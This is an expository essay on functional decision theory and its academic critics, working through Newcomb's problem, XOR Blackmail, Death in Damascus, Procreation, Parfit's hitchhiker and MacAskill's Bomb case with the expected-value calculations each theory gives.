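# Functional Decision Theory and Its Academic Critics

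## What the dispute is about and how the theory chooses

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice under which an agent should choose as if she were setting the output of the mathematical function that her reasoning computes, wherever that function runs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed it in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) as a replacement for two older theories that philosophers have argued over since the 1970s. Under causal decision theory (CDT), one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), one should choose the act that would be the best news, counting every correlation between act and outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and FDT has found more supporters around that institute than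 in philosophy departments. Academic critics have argued that FDT gives wrong advice and that too much of it is unspecified for anyone to be sure what it advises.

The three theories seldom disagree about everyday choices. If an act correlates only with things it causes, all three rank the options the same way. They start to disagree when someone else's behaviour matches the agent's own but neither influences the other.

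### Two prisoners who reason alike

The first example in the 2017 paper is a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins. An agent and her twin are in separate rooms, unable to communicate, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator receives nothing. The dollar amounts represent everything each of them cares about, so neither has a reason to be kind to the other. Both know that they reason in the same way and will weigh the same considerations.

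A CDT agent defects. Nothing she does can affect her twin's choice, and defecting earns her $1,000 more whatever the twin chooses. Her twin reasons the same way, so they each get $1,000.

An EDT agent cooperates. Learning that she had cooperated would be good news, because it would be excellent evidence that her twin had cooperated too.

An FDT agent also cooperates, though her reasoning is closer in form to the CDT agent's. She notices that the same reasoning is taking place in both rooms and asks how it ought to end. She gets $1,000,000 if it ends in cooperation and $1,000 if it ends in defection, so she chooses cooperation. She never supposes that her act has a causal effect on the other room.

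Nobody disputes that the cooperating pair ends up richer. Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) reports in *On Functional Decision Theory* that, according to standard lore in philosophy, an agent is sometimes better off being irrational. One of his examples is the twin dilemma, where the rational twins do worse but are still rational. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this view. They think that if a way of choosing reliably leaves agents with more of what they want in cases like this one, then it is the rational way to choose. Much of the later argument is about whether that inference holds and what "more" means in it.

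The dilemma is also the simplest model of acausal trade, an exchange of benefits between agents who cannot communicate or affect each other. Each agent gives something up to provide what the other wants, expecting that a counterpart who reasons in a suitably similar way is doing the same. This looks pointless to a CDT agent, because she would take a loss without causing the other party to give anything in return. An FDT agent can have a reason to trade, provided that the other party's choice depends on the same reasoning as hers.

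### Newcomb's problem and the three rules

David Lewis argued in 1979 that the twin dilemma has the same structure as an older puzzle, Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor whose past predictions have been right 99% of the time put the million into box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B. The contents are now fixed. The agent can take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Philosophers call a choice "Newcomb-like" when the act correlates with the outcome but does not cause it.

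To state the three rules exactly, let V be the utility of the outcome, E an expected value, and x whatever the agent has observed. Each rule tells her to pick the act a that makes one expression as large as possible:

- EDT: E(V | Act = a, Obs = x). The agent conditions on the act. She treats it as a piece of evidence and updates all her beliefs on it.
- CDT: E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x). The agent intervenes on the act. She changes it by hand in her model of the world and lets only its effects change with it.
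- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)). The agent intervenes on the output of her decision function, and everything that depends on that output changes with it.

The "do" operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It works on a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. It sets one variable, recomputes everything downstream of it, and leaves the rest unchanged. This differs from conditioning on the variable. For example, finding the street wet is evidence of rain, so conditioning on wetness raises the probability of rain, but wetting the street with a hose does not raise it.

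In the third expression, P stands for the agent's probabilities and G for her graph, which now has to include arrows from mathematical facts to physical events. She sets the variable that represents the FDT procedure's output on P, G and x. The model is therefore self-referential, because it contains a variable for the output of a calculation on the model itself. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this does no harm, since she can reason about the variable without knowing its value, and logicians have known since the 1930s how to build structures that contain accurate descriptions of themselves. A harder problem is that a fixed function has only one output on a given input, so at least one of the two suppositions she compares is logically impossible. Philosophers call such a supposition a counterpossible. The 2017 paper contains no general method for evaluating counterpossibles, and the agent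 instead receives a graph showing what would change.

If the EDT agent one-boxes, she is 99% confident that box B is full, so one-boxing has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. (The paper gives $999,000 here, apparently by mistake, since it gives $990,000 for the same calculation a few pages later.) If she two-boxes, she has a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, for an expected value of $11,000, so she takes one box.

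The CDT agent assigns probability p to box B being full. Her graph has no arrow from her act to the box, so p is the same whatever she does. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which simplifies to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so she takes both boxes. The predictor can anticipate this reasoning, so she will usually find box B empty.

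The FDT agent's graph has an arrow from the output of her decision function to her act. It has another from that output to the prediction, because the predictor worked out what the function would do. Setting the output to "one box" therefore makes box B 99% likely to be full, and setting it to "two boxes" makes it 99% likely to be empty. Her expected payoff is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking two, so she takes one.

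An FDT agent who knows all this is already nearly sure that the box is full, so one might object that she may as well take the extra $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this objection changes her act while keeping her decision function fixed. For her to take both boxes, the function would have had to output "two boxes", and the predictor, who is good at working out that function, would then have left box B empty. This reasoning doesn't require any signal to travel back in time.

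The EDT and FDT agents arrive at identical figures here, but the smoking lesion is the traditional case that separates the two theories. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer. An agent who follows the plain form of EDT abstains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A CDT agent smokes, and so does an FDT agent, because the lesion does not predict anyone's reasoning and so stays the same when she varies the output of her function. Allan Gibbard and William Harper had argued in 1978 that a rational agent could not consistently both one-box and smoke, and the main formal claim for FDT is that a single rule yields both. The example is weak evidence that the theories differ, though. Defenders of EDT reply that an agent who notices her own craving already has the evidence, so smoking adds nothing to it,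 and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves recommend that philosophers abandon the example.

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) distinguishes the theories by which non-causal correlations their agents take into account. A CDT agent counts none, an EDT agent counts all, and an FDT agent counts only those that run through the output of her own algorithm. This is a fair summary from a critic, and it shows that FDT depends on a way to identify those correlations.

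### What happens when the agent sees something first

The expressions for FDT and CDT also differ in where the observation x appears. In the CDT expression, x stands on its own after the bar, so the agent conditions on it. She discards every possibility that conflicts with what she has seen, then compares acts. In the FDT expression, x appears only as an input to the function.

An FDT agent's model has one variable for what her function outputs on seeing x and another for what it outputs on seeing y. Seeing x tells her which variable to set, but she still treats seeing y as something that could have happened. When she asks how things would go if her function gave a different output on x, part of the answer may be that she would probably never have seen x. This is why an FDT agent would leave the $1,000 behind even if box B were transparent and she could see the million inside it, which many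 people find very hard to accept as advice.

In two footnotes, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they prefer a different formulation from the one in their equations. In it, the agent chooses a whole policy, a rule that assigns an act to each observation she might make, and then performs the act it assigns to what she observes. They left this version out to keep the exposition simple. As far as they could tell, the two versions differ only in some dilemmas with several agents.

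### Where the theory came from

Choosing by policy was already the central idea of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed on the LessWrong forum in 2009. Under UDT, an agent follows the policy that looks best from her prior, the probabilities she held before observing anything in the problem. Yudkowsky was developing his timeless decision theory at about the same time. MIRI's *New paper*, a 2017 post announcing the first paper on FDT, describes the new theory as the successor to Yudkowsky's and a generalization of Dai's. In MIRI's view, timeless decision theory was wrong to condition on observations. UDT avoided that mistake, but its name had come to cover several different proposals, and it carried philosophical commitments that were hard to explain to outsiders. FDT was meant to cover what these proposals had in common.

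Philosophers had explored similar ideas for some time. David Gauthier argued in the 1990s that it can be rational to honour an assurance because it was to one's advantage to give it sincerely. Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) contains the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. In 2010, Christopher Meacham explored the idea that one should act as one would have bound oneself to act. Justin Fisher developed a decision theory based on dispositions, and Wolfgang Spohn argued in 2012 that even causal decision theorists should one-box. The 2017 paper's short list of forerunners includes most of these writers. Yudkowsky and Soares claim as their own contribution a single rule that needs no adjustment from one problem to the next.

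### Who has argued what

The longer manuscript came first. According to MIRI's second *New paper* announcement, on "Functional Decision Theory", its authors shortened the manuscript after feedback from philosophers, and the material they cut became a separate paper by Soares and Benjamin Levinstein, a decision theorist then at Rutgers and the University of Illinois. Journals responded very differently to the two papers.

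Schwarz refereed the longer paper for a philosophy journal and recommended that the editors accept a resubmission with major revisions. The editors rejected it because it had already been through one round of revision and still had serious problems. Schwarz then published much of his report on his blog, which is unusual. He says there that he thinks FDT is wrong, but he does not consider that a reason to reject a paper, since he is rarely convinced by the papers he reads in print. His separate complaint is that the paper, though it made a significant point, was unclear, was wrongly placed in the existing literature, and did not support its main claims with coherent arguments. The rejection was therefore not the profession's verdict on the theory.

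*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presents FDT as an answer to counterexamples that affect both CDT and EDT. It appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the discipline's leading journals.

MacAskill posted his critique in 2019, between the rejection and that publication. He had read a revised version of the Levinstein paper but aimed his objections at the 2017 paper. He began by observing that many people in the "rationality community" around LessWrong took FDT very seriously, that academic decision theorists did not, and that the two groups had hardly discussed it in public. He said that his note was sloppier than a philosophy paper and that he was not much of a decision theorist. Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, replied in the comments that FDT was vague partly by design, and that critics would do better to look at UDT, which has a definite standard of success,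 the highest expected utility according to the agent's own prior.

Levinstein is a professor, so the dispute is not quite one of outsiders against professors. The academics also disagree among themselves, including over CDT and EDT, and they are widely split on Newcomb's problem. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, a poll of professional philosophers, 39% of the 1,071 who answered the question accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31% accepted or leaned towards one, and 31% gave some other answer (people could endorse more than one). *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a commentary on the poll, reports a much stronger preference among decision theorists, with 73% for two boxes and 21% for one. Its author, who favours one-boxing, calls the decision theorists "astonishingly wrong". There were only 48 of them, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the preference for two boxes is clear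 enough.

These figures measure opinion on one problem, so they are weak evidence of support for FDT. Most academic one-boxers need not have any sympathy for FDT, because EDT also recommends one-boxing, though some versions of EDT recommend two-boxing. A few academics do come close to FDT's motivation from a different starting point. Preston Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) begins with the one-boxers' taunt to two-boxers, "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", and concludes that the riches of EDT agents do not vindicate EDT, because their success does not carry over to other problems. Greene wants theorists to look for the theory that does best at bringing about what is of value. According to *Newcomb's Problem*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the volume containing the essay, this approach leads to one-boxing even with transparent boxes when applied to an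 agent's dispositions to choose. Schwarz calls the recommendation to one-box in the transparent case insane.

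## Whether agents who follow the theory end up better off

The main argument for FDT is that its followers get more of what they want. Newcomb's problem is poor evidence for this, because two-boxers do not accept that a one-boxer's million shows she chose well. Levinstein and Soares concede that intuitions about it are too divided to settle anything, so they look for cases in which nearly everyone should agree on the right act. They aim to show that EDT fails in some of these cases, that CDT fails in others, and that FDT gets them all right. In two manuscript versions they call the counterexamples "fatal" to the older theories, but the abstract printed in *The Journal of Philosophy* omits that word.

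### The termite letter

Their case against EDT is XOR Blackmail, which Soares and Benja Fallenstein had published in 2015. ("XOR" is the logician's "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.) A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy and accurate predictor, known for honesty, finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. According to the letter, the predictor has sent it if and only if exactly one of these statements is true:

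- The house has no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter.
- The house has termites, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

The letter arrives, and what it says is true. Should she pay?

An EDT agent pays. She already has the letter, so paying would mean that the house is clean and refusing would mean that it is infested, and she compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000. A CDT agent refuses, because nothing she does now can affect the termites. An FDT agent also refuses, because she thinks that a different output of her decision function would have changed whether the letter came but not whether the house had termites.

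To see what the habit of paying costs, take 1,000 houses of which 100 are infested, and a predictor who never errs. If every owner would pay, letters go to the 900 clean houses and the owners hand over $900,000. If every owner would refuse, letters go to the 100 infested houses and nobody hands over anything. The termites do the same damage both times. In general, if p is the probability of termites, being a payer costs $1,000 × (1 − p) on average. (Levinstein and Soares make it a flat $1,000, because their sum also charges payers with infested houses, who would never get the letter.)

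The reply that defenders of EDT give to the smoking lesion does not work here. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an EDT agent pays even if she knows her own mind perfectly and is nearly sure that she will pay, so anyone who can predict her can take her money by sending her carefully constructed good news. But an evidentialist can point out that, among the people who hold a letter, every payer has no termites and every refuser has them, so the payers are far richer. The refusers do better only if one also counts the homeowners who never got a letter.

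In a later paper, *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) construct a case without a predictor. John's captors toss a fair coin and will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, he sees a light that matches the coin with 90% reliability, green for heads and red for tails. If he sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure that any later light is also red. His captors then erase his memory of the round, and he is certain that he makes the same choice whenever he sees red.

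John now sees red. If he does not pay, he should be 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he does pay, the two lights are either red and red, which makes torture 90% likely, or green and red, which makes it 50% likely. He cannot tell which, so his confidence drops to between 50% and 90%. An EDT agent therefore pays to make the light less informative, even though the coin has already landed. CDT and FDT agents do not pay the dollar.

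Isaacs and Levinstein think this case supports David Lewis's complaint that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational" better than XOR Blackmail does. They acknowledge that their argument depends on a disputed assumption. Some philosophers hold that learning about one's own place in the world should change one's beliefs about what the world is like only through what it implies about the world as a whole. On that view, paying does not make John any less confident of torture, and the argument fails. The argument also gives no reason to prefer FDT to CDT, since agents of both kinds refuse to pay.

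### Death in Damascus and the random coin

The case against CDT begins with a story that Gibbard and Harper introduced to decision theory in 1978. In Levinstein and Soares's version, Death meets an agent in Damascus and tells her he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. She values her life at $1,000 and dies if she and Death are in the same city. Yesterday, Death predicted which city she would choose and planned to go there. His predictions are perfect, and he cannot change his plans.

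Let q be a CDT agent's credence (her degree of confidence) that she will stay. Since Death predicts perfectly, q is also her credence that he will be in Damascus. But when she compares acts she treats his location as fixed, so her options have these values:

- Staying: 1,000 × (1 − q)
- Fleeing: 1,000 × q − 1

Suppose that q starts at 0.9. Staying is then worth $100 and fleeing $899, so she leans towards Aleppo. This is evidence that she will go there, and so that Death will too. She lowers q and works out the values again. James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius, using Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, hold that she should continue until her credences stop changing. That happens when the two options are equally good:

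1,000 − 1,000q = 1,000q − 1, so q = 1,001 / 2,000 = 0.5005

She ends up with a credence of 0.5005 that she will stay and 0.4995 that she will flee, and values each option at $499.50.

Causal decision theorists disagree about what she should do. Joyce permits either act, and Arntzenius thinks that CDT determines only what she should believe. In an earlier draft, Levinstein and Soares had her decide by a mental coin weighted to match her credences, and argued that those credences should match how often she actually does each thing. In the version they submitted to the journal, they add the mental coin to her options. In both versions she flees almost half the time, and because Death can predict how the coin lands, she then pays a dollar to die in Aleppo. An FDT agent accepts that Death will be in whichever city she chooses, so she stays in Damascus and saves the dollar.

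Wasting a dollar half the time is a small loss, but in 2014 Arif Ahmed, a prominent defender of EDT, described a version in which more is at stake. Someone offers to sell the agent a truly random coin for $1. Death can foresee whether she will buy it, but not how it will land. If she buys the coin and uses it to choose her city, she has a 50% chance of living, whereas without it she is certain to die.

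A CDT agent declines the coin. She calculates that a toss is worth half the value of surviving minus half the cost of fleeing, or $500 − $0.50 = $499.50, wherever Death is. She already values staying and fleeing at $499.50 each, so paying for the coin would reduce her expected value to $498.50. (Levinstein and Soares make the journey free, so their figures are $500 without the coin and $499 with it.) EDT and FDT agents buy the coin because they compare an even chance of survival with certain death.

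The CDT agent has the facts right. As Yudkowsky and Soares explain, she believes that she will die without the coin and that it would give her an even chance of surviving. But instead of using those beliefs to choose, she uses suppositions in which her act varies while Death's location stays fixed, and under those suppositions the coin is useless. Probably few people would follow her, but the result may not hold for every form of CDT. Levinstein and Soares allow that a version other than Joyce's or Arntzenius's might recommend buying the coin.

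### Olympus, the button and the lesion

Death on Olympus is their attempt to cover the remaining versions. Aleppo is free to reach, and the agent can now pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus as a third option. If she dies there, she gets a conversation with the gods worth $1,501, for a net gain of $500. If she survives, she has a net loss of $1, because her life is still worth $1,000.

| Where the agent goes | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
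|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is, either city pays more than the mountain. Every standard version of CDT therefore rules out the climb, and the CDT agent dies in a city with nothing. The only exception Levinstein and Soares know of is Spohn's one-boxing version. The FDT agent expects Death to be wherever she goes, so she climbs and gets $500, as does the EDT agent.

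This case applies more widely than the coin case, but it is less neutral. One-boxing also pays less than two-boxing whatever the opaque box contains, and a philosopher who takes both boxes for that reason can reject Olympus on the same grounds.

The paper's last two cases show how much FDT's advice can depend on how one draws the graph. In Andy Egan's Psychopath Button, an agent would like to kill all psychopaths by pressing a button, but is confident that only a psychopath would press it. A CDT agent who deliberates in Joyce's way will almost always refrain from pressing it, while an FDT agent will always refrain if being a psychopath consists in being disposed to make such choices, and so depends on what her function outputs.

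In Joyce's Murder Lesion, an agent can shoot a despot, which is worth 10 if she hits and −30 if she misses. A fifth of the population have a lesion that makes them more likely to shoot and certain to miss. Levinstein and Soares argue that a lesion cannot change the output of a fixed function, so it must influence the act in some other way. In the version they work out, an FDT agent shoots, because the expected value of shooting is 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. They admit that people who shoot may do worse on average than people who don't, and attribute this to factors outside an FDT agent's control. Causal decision theorists say much the same about two-boxers who find the opaque box empty in Newcomb's problem.

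### How defenders of the older theories reply

This kind of argument does not persuade Schwarz. He says most causal decision theorists would deny that CDT gets Ahmed's coin wrong, and that he knows of no case in which CDT, "properly spelled out", gives a problematic verdict. He suspects Ahmed would say the same about EDT. Ahmed and Huw Price have argued that the medical cases against EDT would have to be highly unusual to work. Kocurek, a causal decision theorist, tries to solve one of FDT's main technical problems in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, but he grants the verdicts against CDT and EDT only for the sake of discussion. So the agreement Levinstein and Soares hoped for does not exist, at least among specialists.

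Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* offers another reply, which distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. A two-boxer can say that she was offered an empty box and made the best of it. Wells thinks this is a good answer to the taunt "why ain'cha rich?", and constructs a problem in which the taunt works against EDT instead. The two-boxer's answer is less helpful in Death in Damascus, because a CDT agent predictably picks the one city where she cannot survive.

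Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, look for a case in which a CDT agent loses money it could have kept by buying nothing. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy. Both believe her prediction is 75% likely to be right.

Whichever box the buyer takes has only a 25% chance of holding the $3, so paying $1 for it loses $0.25 on average. A CDT buyer still buys one, because the seller must have filled at least one box. The buyer's probabilities for the two boxes therefore add up to at least 1, and one of them must be at least one half. Buying that box seems to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 on average.

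The seller can make the loss certain by offering on Monday, after making her prediction, to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The CDT buyer foresees taking a box on Tuesday and losing $0.25 on average, and so pays, although refusing both offers would have cost nothing.

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a seller who adjusts the $3 can exploit the buyer by predicting their choice even slightly better than chance. They mention a rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. A buyer who can toss an unpredictable coin is harder to exploit, but a seller who can see the toss and then empty the boxes can still profit. I think this argument is stronger than any involving Death, because the prediction need not be perfect or supernatural. But EDT agents refuse the boxes too, so it counts against CDT without favouring FDT over EDT.

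### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT appears to do at least as well as CDT and EDT in every fair problem. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. This claim is more general than their criticisms of CDT and EDT, which don't show that FDT has no faults of its own.

Yudkowsky and Soares need some restriction to fair problems because no theory can do best in every problem. A mind reader could give $1,000,000 to everyone who follows EDT and nothing to anyone else. Even always picking the option that comes first alphabetically would do well if a predictor rewarded people for following that rule. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because its predictor disregards people's reasons for taking one box.

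Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the definition of a fair problem is informal, and make their claim conditional on someone finding a satisfactory way to formalize it. A footnote shows why that is difficult. Suppose that someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anybody who acts as the copy does. The outcome depends only on the act, so the game seems to fit the definition, but an FDT agent always loses and a CDT agent might win. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the game unfair, and would compare the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent who is punished for acting as a copy of a CDT agent does. But they know of no general, principled way to find such a counterpart for every problem. Their support for the claim is that they have been unable to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses.

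Schwarz objects to the word "depends" in the definition of a fair problem. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often beat FDT, and evidentialists will say that this is the right standard. If it means what causal decision theorists mean, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. The definition gives the intended result only if the prediction counts as depending on the agent's behaviour, which is FDT's own view of dependence and the one its opponents reject. The objection seems right to me. Someone who already accepts FDT's view can use the definition to tell fair problems from unfair ones, but it gives nobody else a reason to accept that view.

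Schwarz concedes that selfish FDT agents often do better on average than selfish CDT agents across a population, but he doesn't think this is the right test of a theory. He also argues that CDT agents can get the same benefits if they care about different things. Twins who care about each other's prison sentences will cooperate under CDT, and a proud enough person will refuse to pay a blackmailer. To build a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent who cares what happens to others. A commenter named James objected in 2022 that this abandons the distinction between goals and strategies. His objection is fair as a criticism of the theory, since the twin dilemma stipulates that neither twin cares about the other, but it doesn't undermine Schwarz's proposal as advice on what to build.

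### Procreation

Schwarz also offers a case in which he thinks FDT agents plainly do worse. An agent is deciding whether to have a child, and knows that having one would make her life miserable. She has reason to believe that her father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. An FDT agent then reasons as follows:

1. Her father's choice depended on the same function as hers.
2. If that function's output were "don't have a child", he would probably have had none, and she would probably not exist.
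3. She would rather exist miserably than not exist.
4. She should therefore have a child.

A CDT agent in her position takes her own existence as settled, so she has no child and avoids the misery. Schwarz thinks the problem is that FDT makes an agent consider more than the effects of her own dispositions. She has to ask what would follow if FDT recommended the act to everyone who uses it, including people who chose before she was born.

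A commenter gave the first reply in 2019, arguing that the story is impossible because if the father faced the same choice, then so did his father, and so on without end. The commenter added that if the link between the generations is only probable, FDT at least makes the agent more likely to exist. Schwarz answered that he had meant the probabilistic version all along, and that he saw no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in it. The regress is not a serious problem for Schwarz, because it can stop with an ancestor who wrongly believed that his own father had faced the choice, and everything the present agent believes may still be true.

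James argued that the father's choice must have been different, because the father's existence did not depend on his decision in the way that the agent's depends on hers. The two decisions would then no longer be linked. Schwarz replied that he had said only that the agent has reason to believe her father faced the same choice. He added that CDT and EDT handle this without paradox. He was willing to be corrected, but wanted to see FDT properly applied to the case. There is no agreed procedure for doing that, so Schwarz's verdict about what FDT recommends is also somewhat uncertain.

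Another commenter complained in 2022 that Procreation is an unfair comparison, because a CDT agent chooses between a good life and a bad one, while an FDT agent chooses between a bad life and no life at all. But the options in Newcomb's problem are also unequal, since CDT agents usually face an empty box and FDT agents a full one. If unequal options disqualify Procreation, they also disqualify Newcomb's problem, the best-known case in which FDT agents get rich.

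A better defence would start from the game with the copy. In Procreation, the father follows FDT whichever theory his child follows, so only an FDT child has to treat his choice as tied to her own. The defence could instead give each child a father who follows the child's theory. CDT fathers, expecting misery, would have no children, so there would be few CDT children to enjoy the better life. A supporter of FDT who used this defence would have to say how to score people who never exist, and would need the general rule for matching problems that Yudkowsky and Soares say they do not have.

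## Whether to keep to a policy after seeing the evidence

The disagreement in Procreation over what to treat as settled also arises in simpler problems, where an agent has already seen the result of a prediction. She can do what is best given what she now knows, or keep to the policy she would have wanted beforehand.

### The driver and the transparent boxes

In Parfit's hitchhiker, as Yudkowsky and Soares tell it, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers to take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the agreement but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Should she pay once she is safely in the city?

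A CDT agent doesn't pay, because the driver has nothing more to give her. An EDT agent doesn't pay either, because she already knows she is safe and paying would be evidence only of a loss. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly agree to the deal, and the driver usually leaves them there. An FDT agent pays, so she usually gets the lift.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this problem is equivalent to Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. There, the predictor puts the million in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The million corresponds to the rescue and the $1,000 to the fare. The two policies have these average values:

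- One-boxing on seeing both full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- Two-boxing on seeing both full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

(The last term in the first line covers a one-boxer whom the predictor misjudges. She finds box B empty and takes the $1,000.) The difference is $979,010. A policy of paying the driver beats a policy of refusing by the same amount if the driver is wrong equally often about honest and dishonest people.

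Many people would nevertheless pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect the wording explains the difference. The hitchhiker story brings death to mind, and refusing to pay means betraying a rescuer. They don't trust intuitions so sensitive to presentation, and offer three arguments for one-boxing.

One argument for keeping to the policy is based on precommitment. Given advance notice, CDT and EDT agents would both commit themselves to one-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares think that if making this commitment is rational, it is also rational to act predictably as though one had made it. Real commitments take foresight and can cost money, and an FDT agent gets the benefit without making them.

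Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, accepts that an agent who can bind herself before the prediction should do so. But he thinks a bound agent makes no decision when she reaches the boxes and only carries out a plan, so her behaviour doesn't show that one-boxing is a rational choice. He also doubts that people should bind themselves before they know which problems they will face. In his Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box for people who would two-box in the original problem, and nothing for people who would one-box. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge, so committed one-boxers get $1,000 and two-boxers get $1,001,000.

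Yudkowsky and Soares would call this unfair, because the payout depends on what people would do in a different problem. But an agent choosing a lifelong commitment also has to consider the unfair problems she is likely to meet. A commenter told Schwarz in 2023 that people constantly reward those they judge trustworthy, whereas vengeful demons are rare. That is a reasonable answer for ordinary life, but it makes the commitment's value depend on facts about the world.

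The argument from the value of information applies only to EDT. Economists usually hold that a fully rational agent never expects new information to make her worse off. An EDT agent one-boxes if she can't see into box B and two-boxes if she can, so she would pay for a blindfold. A CDT agent would not, because she takes both boxes either way.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely most on their argument from utility, that FDT agents end up richer, and say that it gives the other two arguments their force. A two-boxer can reply that someone looking at a full box is no longer choosing whether it will be full. But the transparent boxes are a mild test of the policy, because an agent who follows it gives up only $1,000 and still takes home $1 million.

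### Refusing a blackmailer

Keeping to the policy can cost much more. In Soares and Fallenstein's Mechanical Blackmail, a blackmailer has information that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The agent now receives the demand.

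CDT and EDT agents pay the blackmailer, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000, and this makes them safe to blackmail. An FDT agent refuses, because she thinks that if her decision function returned "refuse" on seeing the demand, the blackmailer would have foreseen it and left her alone.

With a perfect predictor, she never receives the demand. But suppose the blackmailer has a probability e of wrongly expecting a refuser to pay:

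- A policy of paying costs $1,000, because the demand always comes.
- A policy of refusing costs e × $1,000,000 on average.

Refusing is therefore cheaper if e is below 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of 0.09%, at which refusing costs $900 on average. They say that an FDT agent would pay if the error rate were "0.011%", but refusing would then cost only $110, so they probably meant 0.11%. At 0.09%, an FDT agent who receives the demand knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her, but she still refuses and loses the million.

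Schwarz makes refusing look worse by lowering the price to $1. Someone has committed an indiscretion that would ruin him if exposed, and he can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer once. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and the victim is certain that he will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing won't deter anyone. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. An FDT agent refuses because people who refuse seldom receive such threats, but this victim has already received one.

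The commenter James also objected that an FDT agent will pay if the demand is small enough. This is correct, since she refuses only if e is smaller than the demand divided by the damage. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, she refuses to pay $1 only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. Schwarz granted that the answer depends on the error rate, but pointed out that at some level of reliability FDT does tell the victim to accept ruin to save a dollar, which is enough for his example.

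The LessWrong commenter dxu offered another defence, arguing that the person receiving the threat may not be real. On this view, if he would refuse, he is probably a hypothetical version of himself, and his decision settles which he is. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him merely hypothetical. The defence makes more sense if the predictor runs a conscious simulation, since the victim might then be unable to tell whether he is in the simulation.

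Schwarz admits his example isn't much of an objection, because neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts. MacAskill tries to supply a premise that everyone should accept.

### Bomb

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes an agent who must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100.

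A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of the agent to find out which box she would take. The predictor put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, and nothing in Left if it took Left. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note explaining that she had predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and has a happy life. She knows that she will never meet anyone again and that no other prediction will ever affect her choices.

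CDT and EDT agents pay $100 and live. According to MacAskill, an FDT agent takes Left, because if her algorithm's output were "Left", the simulation's would have been too, and there would be no bomb. He thinks this is much less plausible than the worst advice of CDT or EDT. He also thinks it violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of the state of the world and the outcome of each act should choose the act with the most utility.

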